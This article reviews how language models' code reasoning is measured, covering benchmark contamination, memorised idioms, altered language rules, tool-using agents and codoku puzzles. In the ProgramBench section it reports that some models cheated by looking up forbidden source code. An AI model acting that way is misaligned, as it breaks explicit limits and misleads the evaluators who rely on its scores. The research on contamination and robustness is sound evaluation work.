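- GPT-5.2 received the task's identifier and a fragment of its description, and returned the exact change to the code.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier and returned details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

Gemini 3 Flash provides the strongest evidence, because a bare identifier contains almost nothing to reason from. A good programmer could have guessed much of GPT-5.2's answer, since the fragment included the requirement that the software shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so nobody can calculate from them how much contamination raised the scores.

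Another of OpenAI's examples shows how faulty tasks can favour a model with prior knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, based on Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark.

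If a model can't complete an item, that is only weak evidence that the item wasn't in its training data, because a model can benefit from training on something it can't recite. A model may also complete an item by guessing well. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file to change in up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, despite having too little information to work it out. But they also did so in up to 53% of tasks from projects outside the benchmark, so most of that success can't be attributed to training on SWE-bench.

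Two other methods use a model's behaviour to test for contamination. Membership inference estimates whether an item was in the training data, for example from how much probability the model assigns to its text. Methods that need exact probabilities don't work on most commercial models, because their providers don't reveal them. *Cross-Context Verification* gives the model the same question in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution will come back unchanged while a reasoned one will vary. This may work for long programs, but it can't work for output prediction, where every correct answer to a question is the same.

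### Comparing scores before and after a cutoff

A model can't have trained on a question written after its training cutoff, the date when its training data stops. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming competitions and labels each with its contest date. A tester can then use only the problems published after a model's cutoff, or after its release if the company hasn't stated a cutoff.

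Problems' publication dates can also reveal contamination. DeepSeek's 33B base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September. Jain and colleagues date the DeepSeek models' release to that September. The instruction-trained version's scores also dropped sharply, including on predicting outputs. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems published after its stated training cutoff of November 2023.

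A lower score on newer problems doesn't prove that the older ones leaked, because the newer ones may be harder. The drop is the sum of the points a model loses to the extra difficulty and the points it had gained on the older problems by training on them. A tester can't work out from the drop alone how much is due to each.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs can separate the effect of contamination (g) from the effect of extra difficulty (h). If a model's training ended before even the older problems appeared, its g is zero and its score falls only by h. Subtracting that fall from the other model's fall gives g. For example, if one model drops by 25 points and a model with such an early cutoff drops by 10 on the same problems, the estimated effect of contamination is 15 points. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

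DeepSeek can be compared with GPT-4 Turbo, whose stated cutoff of April 2023 came before any of the problems appeared. GPT-4 Turbo's scores showed no comparable drop over the following months. DeepSeek's own scores on problems from AtCoder, another competition site, were also fairly steady. So the LeetCode problems probably hadn't become much harder, and contamination is the best explanation for DeepSeek's sharp drop. The exact size of the drop is less certain, because the collection averages only about 18 LeetCode problems a month.

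This method can also miss contamination. Claude 3's cutoff was August 2023, so it could have trained on problems from May to August, but its scores didn't drop sharply on later problems. Either the May to August problems weren't in its training data or they didn't help it much, and comparing scores by date can't show which.

### GPT-4o's two scores

The same question arises for GPT-4o's output scores. With plain prompting, it scored 68.8% on CRUXEval and 41.2% on LiveCodeBench. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to LiveCodeBench's absence from the internet. The LiveCodeBench score is based on only 102 answers, 42 of them correct, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way, but a gap of 27.6 points is too large to be chance.

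The dates don't support their explanation. Their LiveCodeBench questions date from October 2023 to March 2024, and CRUXEval came out in January 2024, also after GPT-4o's stated cutoff. If that cutoff is accurate, neither test should have been in the training data, except perhaps the earliest LiveCodeBench questions. The GPT-4o version they tested came out in August 2024 and may have had later training, but that training could have included either test.

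The LiveCodeBench functions are probably harder too, since Jain and colleagues describe them as more complex than CRUXEval's. *SemCoder* (2024) reports scores for older models on both tests, also without a chain of thought:

| Model | CRUXEval, outputs | LiveCodeBench, outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Zhao and colleagues) | 68.8 | 41.2 | 27.6 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.9 | 34.7 | 12.2 |
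| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.4 | 39.2 | 10.2 |
| Code Llama Instruct 13B | 40.8 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 43.6 | 44.5 | −0.9 |

Code Llama is the most useful comparison because it predates CRUXEval and can't have trained on it. It still scored seven points lower on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval. Some of that gap may be because a Code Llama model wrote CRUXEval's functions, which may suit other Code Llama models. DeepSeek Coder was the exception, but it had probably trained on some of the older LeetCode problems.

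The difference between GPT-4o's 27.6-point gap and Code Llama's 7.0-point gap, about 20 points, isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of contamination. The prompts and the LiveCodeBench questions differed, and the extra difficulty probably didn't lower both models' scores by the same number of points. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o did hardly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that many of the benchmark's programs are too long for any of these models to follow without writing down the steps. A stronger model's score can then fall further, because it starts higher on short functions. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's gap shrank to six points.

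Difficulty therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of the gap, though these scores can't rule out contamination. A proper test would compare models whose training cutoffs fall before CRUXEval's publication with models of similar ability whose cutoffs fall after it, using the same prompts for both sets of questions.

### Keeping the questions new

Problems with known release dates guard against contamination only until newer models train on them. *Beyond Passing Tests* treats the sixth version of LiveCodeBench as useful mainly for comparison with earlier work. The last public set of a successor, LiveCodeBench Pro, covers July to September 2025, so testing a model with a 2026 training cutoff requires collecting problems from later contests.

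A recent date also doesn't guarantee that the code is new. *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (2026) points out that programmers often copy code between projects, so a function may be years older than the problem it appears in.

For output prediction, the easiest remedy is to keep the program and change the input. Having memorised the output of f("xxxxaaee") doesn't help a model predict f("beeaa"). Contamination may be one reason GPT-5.2 did much worse on CRUXEval functions when the inputs were changed. Changing the inputs doesn't solve the problem for programming by example if the model has already memorised the program.

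Newly generated programs can protect all three families, which is why *Codoku* builds its puzzles from scratch. But if a language model writes the new programs, it may produce near copies of the public code it learned from, so testers should search for near copies of new programs too, at least in the public collections.

Another option is to keep the test private. SWE-bench Pro uses some private code, along with public code whose licences may discourage companies from training on it. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, because it showed fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken. Some of the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

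The auditors found these faults by reading the tasks and their reference solutions, which outsiders can't do with a private test. Tests built on program triples can partly avoid this problem, because a tester could publish the software that generates the questions and a sample of them, and keep only the questions used for scoring private. Other researchers could then check the method without seeing the answers.

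## Memorised idioms: when familiar code supplies the answer

A model can also answer from memory when nothing has leaked. A memorised idiom is a common code pattern whose usual behaviour a model can recall without working it out. For example, programmers have written countless loops that find the largest number in a list, and most of them look alike. This function looks like one of them:

```python
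def pick(nums):
    best = nums[0]
    for n in nums:
        if n > nums[0]:
            best = n
    return best
```

The usual version has the line `if n > best`. This one compares each number with the first item in the list, so it returns the last number that is greater than the first. For the input [3, 9, 4, 1], it runs like this:

| n | Is n greater than 3? | best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 3 |
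| 9 | Yes | 9 |
| 4 | Yes | 4 |
| 1 | No | 4 |

The output is 4, but a model that recalled what such loops usually return would answer 9. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake with sorting. After a small change to a standard sorting algorithm, such as different loop bounds, a model often still gives the sorted list. GPT-4's wrong answer of "xxxx" for f("xxxxaaee") may have had a similar cause.

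A leaked answer is normally right for its question, so contamination raises scores. A memorised idiom can raise or lower them, depending on the input. For [3, 4, 9, 1], `pick` returns 9, so a model that mistook it for the usual loop would still answer correctly. Writing new questions doesn't solve the problem, because a new function can still contain an old idiom.

### When relying on an idiom is a fault

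Human programmers use idioms too. An experienced programmer sees a loop like this, thinks "largest number" and moves on. This saves a lot of time and is usually right, but people can also miss the unusual line. According to the Saarland Informatics Campus, Youssef Abdelsalam, Norman Peitek and colleagues have studied where people and language models stumble in the same code, partly in the hope of making code easier to understand.

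Whether the habit is a fault depends on the task. In programming by example, it is part of good induction. If [3, 4, 9, 1] becomes 9 and [2, 5] becomes 5, both the usual loop and `pick` fit, and the usual loop is the sensible choice. In input prediction, the mistake may not show, because the model can choose an input for which the idiom and the code agree. If asked for an input that makes `pick` return 9, a model that mistook `pick` for the usual loop could answer [9] and be right.

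In output prediction, a model that relies on a loop's resemblance to other loops isn't deducing the output, because the resemblance makes an answer probable at best. The prompt in *CRUXEval* explicitly requires the output of the code as written, "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete".

A tester can find out which a model is doing by editing the code. A meaning-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not its behaviour, so the answer should stay the same. Other edits change the behaviour, and the answer should change with it. Starting from the usual loop and the input [3, 9, 4, 1]:

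| Edit | Is the meaning the same? | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 |
| `n > best` becomes `best < n` | Yes | 9 |
| `best` becomes `smallest` throughout | Yes | 9 |
| `n > best` becomes `n > nums[0]` | No | 4 |
| `n > best` becomes `n < best` | No | 1 |

A model that relied on the variable's name might answer 1 in the third row, and one that relied on the idiom would answer 9 in the last two. Both kinds of edit are necessary, because a model that always answered 9 would get the first three rows right without reading the code.

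### Altered inputs, rewritten code and new names

Spiess and colleagues, whose near-perfect *CRUXEval* scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came up earlier, tested 14 models on altered versions of the benchmark. Eleven were open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro. They made three kinds of change, one at a time:

- They altered each input while respecting its type, ran the function to get the new output, and kept ten new inputs per function. This was possible for 684 of the 800 functions.
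- They rewrote the code in four ways: swapping the two sides of an operation, swapping the branches of an `if` statement, turning `for` loops into `while` loops or the reverse, and inserting code that has no effect.
- They replaced the names in each function with names from 50 popular Python projects, choosing common names more often. The new names were therefore ordinary words that probably had nothing to do with the function.

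For the last two, they ran the code again to check that the output hadn't changed. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Every altered input right | Rewritten code | New names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
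| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 64.9 | 62.9 | 29.7 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.2 | 43.3 | 4.4 | 37.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 40.9 | 41.8 | 16.8 | 43.0 | 40.5 |

The last two columns cover all 800 functions. These models' scores on the unaltered code for that full set were within two points of those in the first column.

Apart from GPT-5.2, the models did fairly well. The open models lost an average of 1.1 points on altered inputs. New names lowered the 14 models' scores by an average of 4.3 points, or about 2.8 without GPT-5.2, and the drop was statistically significant for only six of the 14. If the models had been getting most of their answers from helpful variable names, their scores would have fallen far more. But *CRUXEval* calls every function f, and its short functions may not have had many helpful names to begin with.

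Rewriting the code hurt some models more than renaming did. Nemotron 14B, which NVIDIA trained for reasoning about code, lost 10.8 points from rewriting and only 2.5 from renaming. This could mean that it relies on familiar code structure. It could also mean that the rewritten code is harder to follow, even though the answer is the same, because a `while` loop has to update its own counter and inserted code gives the model more to read.

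Altering the input only partly tests for reliance on idioms. If a function really does find the largest number in a list, a model that recalls this will be right for any list. The altered input exposes the reliance only if the code departs from the usual pattern, as `pick` does, and the two give different outputs for that input. Altering the input much more reliably exposes recall of a particular question and its answer.

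### Getting every input right

The middle column of the table uses a stricter measure than average accuracy, which Spiess and colleagues call program-level strict robustness:

strict robustness = (functions with every altered input right) ÷ (all functions)

A model that gets nine of a function's ten altered inputs right scores 0.9 for that function in the average but 0 on this measure. The reasoning is that someone who understands a function should be able to predict its output for any input. `pick` shows why this measure is useful, since a model that mistook it for the usual loop would be right for [3, 4, 9, 1] but wrong for [3, 9, 4, 1].

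The measure distinguishes models with similar average accuracy. Nemotron 7B and Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B had almost the same accuracy on altered inputs, at 43.3% and 41.8%. But Qwen got every input right for 16.8% of the functions and Nemotron for only 4.4%, so Nemotron's successes were scattered over more functions.

Spiess and colleagues call the gap between GPT-5.2's 99.1% and its 56.1% concerning, but 56.1% is higher than one might expect from a model that got 79.6% of the altered inputs right. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have got all ten inputs right for only about 10% of the functions (0.796¹⁰ ≈ 0.10), so the mistakes must have been concentrated in certain functions. It got every altered input right on more than half of the functions, and a little over half of the inputs right on the rest. This suggests that some functions were too hard for it to follow under the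 test conditions, rather than that it was slightly unreliable on all of them.

Strict robustness also counts a small slip as a failure to understand. A model that follows a function correctly but miscopies one letter of a long string in one answer gets no credit for the other nine inputs.

### Why GPT-5.2's scores fell

Some altered inputs made a function stop with an error, and Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of these cases separately. GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15% of them, compared with 49% for Gemini 3 Pro and 72% for GPT-5 Nano. Most of the failure came from the prompt, which asked for an output value and didn't mention errors. When the team added an instruction about errors and an example, GPT-5.2's score rose to 81% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 98%.

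The team then tried a longer prompt, which also told the models to keep track of data types, on the ordinary questions that cause no errors. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as before. GPT-5.2 did not:

| GPT-5.2 | Original inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 99.1 | 79.6 |
| Longer prompt | 76.2 | 76.0 |

The functions and inputs in the first column were identical both times, but adding a few lines of instructions lowered the score by 23 points and nearly eliminated the gap between original and altered inputs.

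One explanation is that GPT-5.2 recognised the exact questions. It scored 99% when the prompt, code and input were all as published in *CRUXEval*, and between 76% and 80% when any one of the three was different. If it was recalling answers to the published questions, any change to the text might have disrupted its recall and left it to rely on its real ability to predict outputs. This explanation is inferred from the scores, and Spiess and colleagues don't propose it. The dates are consistent with it, because OpenAI's model listing, *GPT-5.2*, gives a knowledge cutoff of August 31, 2025, more than a year and a half after *CRUXEval* came out.

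The longer prompt may also have made the model predict errors too readily. Spiess and colleagues found that the model wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. If those cases were spread evenly over the questions, they would account for only about 4 of the 23 points. An accidental difference in settings between the runs would produce the same pattern as recall, although nothing in their description suggests one.

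A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that GPT-5.2 was probably answering without any working. Spiess and colleagues ran the three commercial models on their default settings, as many developers do. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro reason by default, but GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*. The guide recommends encouraging the model to outline its steps at that setting, but the *CRUXEval* prompt allowed only the answer. Other OpenAI models have scored far lower with reasoning off, and a model that can't write down its steps is likely to fail specifically on long or intricate functions.

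This also explains why GPT-5 Nano beat the much larger GPT-5.2 by 17 points on altered inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it overfit less. But they had no evidence about how OpenAI made Nano, and the difference in reasoning seems a likelier cause.

But a lack of reasoning makes the 99.1% harder to explain, because a model that could trace almost every published function without reasoning would be unlikely to fail on nearly a quarter of the same functions with new variable names. The most plausible explanation is that recall raised the score on the published functions and the lack of reasoning lowered the scores on the other versions. Running GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort on all the versions would test the effect of reasoning. Running it at its default setting on newly written functions of the same kind would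 test the effect of recall, which a score closer to 76% than to 99% would support.

GPT-5.2's fall, the most striking result in the study, is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on idioms. Gemini 3 Pro's results are more informative. It lost less than a point when the names changed and 3.5 points when the code was rewritten, so on short functions it relied very little on the code looking familiar.

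### Names and structure in other tests

Names matter more when they say something about the answer. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tests whether models can work out a function's type, meaning what kind of data it takes and returns. A name like `is_empty` almost gives this away, because a function with that name nearly always returns true or false. The paper compares accuracy before and after replacing the names:

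robustness = accuracy with new names ÷ accuracy with the original names

OpenAI's o3 had the highest robustness, at 64.29%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 61.77%, so even these two lost more than a third of their accuracy. In Spiess and colleagues' test, new names reduced GPT-5 Nano's accuracy by only about 3%. The task probably explains much of this contrast, although the models also differ, because the name `best` is of little use in working out whether the output is 9 or 4.

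In larger programs, models can also rely on what code usually does. *RepoReasoner* (2026) asks models to predict outputs in code from whole projects, and every model did worse on a rewritten version. In one case, the code creates a dictionary and a function called `validate_coerce` checks its properties. The models understood the original but struggled to notice invalid properties in the rewritten version. They seem to have expected the check to succeed, as it usually does. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation in general, but the rewriting changed the inputs and outputs as well as the code, so the results can't distinguish reliance on idioms from recall of the original questions.

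*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) tests nine models on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. Its design is cleaner because each altered program contains only one change, so if a model's answer changes, the tester knows which edit was responsible.

Coding agents can use tools over many steps, but *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that they are still sensitive to how the surrounding code is structured. The ranking of models by robustness could also change when the same models ran inside a different agent. The paper connects this sensitivity to "shortcut learning", a term that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2020 for neural networks learning superficial regularities instead of the intended rule. Scores on mathematics tests similarly fall by up to 10% when only the names,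 numbers or phrasing of a problem change.

### Changing the rules of the language

None of these edits tests whether a model's answer changes when the meaning does. One way to test this is to keep the program the same and change the rules of the language. Two studies from 2023 began this line of work. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks with one rule altered, including a version of Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0. If s is "banana", then `s[1]` is "a" in ordinary Python and "b" in theirs. GPT-4 did worse under the altered rules across a range of tasks, though usually better than chance.

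Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped the names of built-in Python functions, which the language permits:

```python
len, sorted = sorted, len
```

After a line of code swaps `len` and `sorted`, `len([3, 1, 2])` returns `[1, 2, 3]` and `sorted([3, 1, 2])` returns `3`. The models generally preferred continuations that ignored the swap, and this preference was often stronger in larger models. More training on ordinary Python had apparently strengthened it.

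Thimmaiah and colleagues, whose altered rules for a small version of C came up earlier, compared two ways of changing them. In the first, familiar symbols exchange meanings, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than". In the second, invented-looking symbols from an old Caucasian script replace the familiar ones, and the prompt defines each of them. Take this program:

```c
i = 1;
while (i < 4) { i = i + 1; }
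```

Under the usual rules, i ends at 4. With the meanings of < and > swapped, the loop checks whether 1 is greater than 4. It isn't, so the loop never runs and i stays at 1. The correct answer now takes less work, but a model has to ignore what < means in nearly all the code it was trained on.

The table gives the percentage of 162 short programs for which models predicted all the final values correctly:

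| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no chain of thought | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain of thought | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most of these models did far worse with the exchanged meanings than with the new symbols. If they had simply been bad at following written rules, the new symbols should have hurt them at least as much. A new symbol has no usual meaning to recall, so the model has to use the definition in the prompt, and several models did this quite well. Most could also read the rules. In a separate check, they matched a rule to its description almost perfectly, even after the exchange.

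Chain-of-thought reasoning tripled Llama's accuracy under the usual rules but didn't help when the operators' meanings were exchanged. Presumably the model wrote out its steps more carefully but still used the usual meaning of + in each one.

The results also depended on how the rules were written. The figures above come from rules that describe each small step. When Thimmaiah and colleagues used a notation with larger steps, QwQ's score for exchanged meanings rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. So QwQ's 7% doesn't show that it was unable to override the familiar meanings.

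Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always managed it on short programs, so not all language models have this weakness. On much longer, randomly generated programs, its accuracy under the step-by-step rules was 69% with the usual meanings, 39% with exchanged meanings and 47% with new symbols. Here the two kinds of change reduced accuracy by similar amounts. Familiar symbols may help a model track its position in a long program even when it isn't relying on them for the answer.

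Predicting every final value takes many steps, so a model might fail because of the length of the task rather than the strange rules. Marinov and colleagues therefore used the same language for a task with a very short answer. The model has to predict whether a program will run or stop with an error and, if it stops, which rule it breaks. They made the faulty programs by adding one of five errors to working ones. In their example, they add the line `n = 0` to a program that finds a square root, and the program then divides by n.

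Swapping the meanings of operators makes even division by zero confusing. If `/` multiplies and `*` divides, `i * 0` is an error and `i / 0` is harmless. For their version with new symbols, Marinov and colleagues chose symbols that are one token each, because the earlier study's symbols took several tokens each and lengthened the model's input.

The open models still did especially poorly when the rules changed, and worse on longer programs. This makes it less likely that the earlier failures came only from the difficulty of tracking so many values. The test included only open models, so it doesn't show whether a model like Gemini would have the same trouble.

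### Code with few idioms

Another approach is to use code for which models have few idioms to recall. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) has models write programs in esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and hardly ever used for real work. The prompt documents the language and describes the problem, and a checker runs the program on six hidden tests. Models that do well can't be relying on thousands of similar programs, but poor results are harder to interpret because these languages are often difficult for people too.

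*OEIS-Equiv* (2026) gets its unusual code from a software search that combines a few basic operations until it has a program that works. The results look very unlike anything a person or a language model would write. Models then have to prove that such a program always gives the same output as a more conventional one. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, which guards against lucky guesses.

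The paper tested three general reasoning models and three models built for formal proofs. For most of the pairs that a one-line script of standard proof commands could settle, none of the six models succeeded. The paper suggests that models can write correct code without being able to reason about it. That goes a little too far, because someone could understand both programs and still not know which proof command to use. The failures would be stronger evidence that models rely on memorised idioms if the same models could prove similar facts about pairs of conventional programs.

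*The Imitation Game* (2026) treats idioms as a training problem, arguing that programming competition problems encourage models to recall templates because the form of each problem reveals which template to use. Its method, MIMIC, turns the reasoning in competition programs into ordinary-language exam questions without programming cues, and uses code to compute the correct answers.

### All three tasks on altered programs

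Most of this work concerns output prediction. Norman Becker and colleagues extended the idea to all three families in *Can LLMs Really Reason about Code?* (2026). Their four datasets cover string processing, array operations and coding challenges in Python and JavaScript, and they made some of the code more complex.

Performance on output prediction was fairly stable across the tasks. Predicting the code was hardest, and smaller models often failed at it. The best models, all commercial, recovered the input perfectly on string tasks where the program always behaves the same way. Most earlier studies found much weaker input prediction. The result is consistent with the view that a model can often solve such questions by working backwards.

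Predicting the code may have ranked as the hardest task partly because more than one program could fit the examples. The alterations were meant to add complexity, so a lower score on altered code wouldn't by itself show that a model had been relying on an idiom.

Becker and colleagues also trained models on one collection of code and tested them on another. Some of the models' ability carried over, most of all for input prediction, but the amount varied greatly with model size and training method. A model that had learned only the idioms of the first collection would have gained little on the second, unless both collections shared those idioms.

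## When the model may run the program

Most of the scores for output and input prediction come from models that couldn't run code. Programmers usually can, and so can coding agents, which connect a model to tools such as a shell and an interpreter. An agent can solve an output prediction task by running the program with a single command, so the Python interpreter does the deduction instead of the model.

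### Finding inputs and programs with an interpreter

Input prediction takes more work, because no command runs a program backwards. An agent can instead guess an input, run the program on it and try again if the output is wrong. A short script can do the guessing:

```python
from itertools import product

def find_input(target):
    for n in range(10):
        for tail in product("ae", repeat=n):
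            guess = target + "".join(tail)
            if f(guess) == target:
                return guess
```

This script adds every combination of a's and e's to the end of the target, starting with the shortest. For the target "xxxxaa", the third guess, "xxxxaae", works. The script is quick only because its author noticed that f removes nothing except a's and e's from the end of a string. A script that tried all strings of lower-case letters in order of length would need nearly eight billion guesses to reach the same answer.

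An agent can also call a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Most solvers used for code are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which can handle conditions on numbers and strings. For input prediction, the conditions are the program's steps and the required output. A solver can sometimes also prove that no input produces the required output, which guessing can't do. But neither guessing nor a solver is likely to reverse a good cryptographic hash function.

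Running code helps less with programming by example. The model can test a program against the known examples, but this won't catch a program that fits them all and fails on other inputs. In CodeARC, many of o3-mini's first attempts contradicted the known examples, and many others fit them but failed on other inputs.

### A perfect score on CRUXEval

*Codoku*, published by a team at ETH Zurich in September 2026, reports a pilot study in which an agent took CRUXEval, a test designed for models without tools. GLM 5.2, working inside the coding agent OpenCode, solved all 1,600 tasks, each within five minutes.

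The team reports no run of GLM 5.2 without tools, so the pilot can't show how much the tools contributed. The tools may have helped little with the outputs, since even GPT-5 Nano gets nearly all of them right without running anything. They probably helped more with the inputs, which have usually been harder for models. A test on which one agent gets a perfect score also can't show whether another agent is better.

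### Whether to take the tools away

One response is to keep such tests and forbid tools. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* defends this choice on the ground that an agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that gives the model context, runs its code and organises its retries. An improvement in an agent's score could come from either, whereas a result obtained without the harness can be attributed to the model.

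The team also suggests that predicting values inside a program is useful in verification, for example when judging a proposed invariant (a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats). This is a weaker argument for banning tools, because an interpreter could supply many of those values. However, it could supply them only for the inputs someone tried, and an invariant has to hold for all inputs.

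*MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark from November, applies the restriction to one agent in a system that does run code. Another agent runs programs written in MLIR, a format that compilers use. The restricted agent has to decide how two such programs are related without seeing what they returned. It is prompted to predict each program's behaviour separately before comparing them.

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) allow only limited execution. Their agents can search a project's files and run small scripts to check how Python behaves, but they can't run the project's own code. This is because preparing a project so that its tests will run takes substantial resources, and training a model on code may require judging a great many attempts.

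The main task is to decide whether two patches, meaning proposed changes to the code, would pass and fail the same tests. In one pair from the web framework Django, both patches are supposed to return the last two digits of a year:

```python
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

For the year 476, both patches seem to give "76", and an agent with ordinary prompting concluded that they were equivalent. The agent reasoned correctly but from a false premise about what `format` meant. The file defines its own function called `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch stops with an error.

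Ugare and Chandra then required the agent to write down its premises, trace every test and finish with a formal conclusion. On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, though the agent took almost three times as many steps. Running the tests would have given the right answer for every pair, since Ugare and Chandra define equivalence by the tests' results, but their method is cheaper and usually right.

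The opposite response is to test agents with all their tools and choose questions that execution can't answer. One such question is whether a program ever finishes. If the program stops, the agent has its answer, but if it is still running after an hour, it may stop a minute later or never. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) reports that leading models were competitive with specialised tools on termination problems from a software verification competition. The models did worse than conventional solvers on logic and planning problems that a computer can always settle in principle.

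Testing whether a model can deduce a program's output requires withholding tools. But most people who use models for programming use them inside agents, where a model that traces code poorly may still do well.

### Running a program without reading it

Programming by example can also let the agent run the hidden program. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, and asks for a new program that behaves the same way. The agent can run the original any number of times but can't open the file to see how it works. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which processes video. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per task, compare the two programs.

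This is largely induction, with an unlimited supply of examples that the agent has to choose for itself, although the documentation also describes much of the program's behaviour. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the tasks. Stronger models have since appeared.

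Yang and colleagues had to block the models' internet access. When they allowed it in a separate experiment, a panel of AI judges flagged the three stronger models tested for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, usually for looking up the original source code even though the prompt explicitly forbade this.

In October 2026, Samway, D'souza and colleagues used the same tasks in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* to test where extra computing power helps most. In their teams, a lead agent hands out work to others. A team whose workers only explored the program and planned, before the lead wrote any code, scored as well as one whose workers helped at every stage, and it cost half as much. Each extra $100 spent on planning raised the score by 3.8 points, compared with at most 2.4 points for any other use.

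This is probably because the agents had to discover what the program did by trying inputs, which several workers could do at once. On Commit0-Lite, where the agent receives an outline of the code and a set of tests, help with writing the code was more valuable. Samway and colleagues also replaced the workers with a much cheaper model. This helped when the workers explored the program, but when they wrote code, the team did worse than the lead agent alone. So weaker models seem able to collect useful examples for a stronger one to generalise from.

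*MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a similar benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, in which models also rebuild whole programs without the source code.

### A program with blanks

The ETH Zurich team wanted a task with a program that an agent couldn't simply run. A codoku puzzle (short for "code sudoku") is a Python function with many of its variables, numbers and operators missing. The agent has to fill every blank so that the function meets several conditions at once. Here is the team's toy example, slightly simplified:

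```
def codoku(a, b):
    c = -CONST               # block "entry"
    if (ID OP ID) == -10:
        ID += CONST          # block "b1"
    else:
        ID += CONST          # block "b2"
    return a + 2 * b + c     # block "exit"
```

ID stands for a variable, CONST for a number and OP for an operator such as + or −. Larger puzzles can also leave out function names, the names of blocks, and the commands `break` and `continue`. The solution has to meet these conditions:

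- The blanks marked CONST use the number 500 once and 0 twice.
- The program has a required control-flow graph, which is a map of its blocks and the possible moves between them. Here, "entry" leads to "b1" or "b2", and both lead to "exit".
- `codoku(10, 20)` returns 1050.
- On that input, the program goes through "entry", "b1" and "exit", in that order.

There are three variables to choose from for each of four blanks, two numbers for each of three blanks, and 25 operators for the last one. That makes 3⁴ × 2³ × 25 = 16,200 possible fillings. Working backwards from the output soon reduces them:

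1. At the start, a is 10 and b is 20, so a + 2b + c equals 50 + c. It has to reach 1050.
2. If c were −500, only zeros would be left for "b1", and the function would return −450. So c must be 0.
3. The update in "b1" therefore has to add 1,000 to the result. The largest number available is 500, which must go to b, because the last line counts b twice. This gives `b += 500`.
4. The remaining 0 goes into "b2".
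5. The condition has to be true when a is 10, b is 20 and c is 0. Only a − b and c − a equal −10.
6. Block "b2" never runs, so its variable can be a, b or c.

Two choices for the condition and three for the unused block give six valid fillings.

To make a puzzle, the team's software starts with a control-flow graph and a path through it. It fills the blocks with statements whose values are still unknown, collects the conditions under which the program follows the path, and uses an SMT solver to find values that satisfy them. Finally, it blanks out parts of the completed program. Every puzzle therefore has at least one solution, and the team can generate new puzzles at any time.

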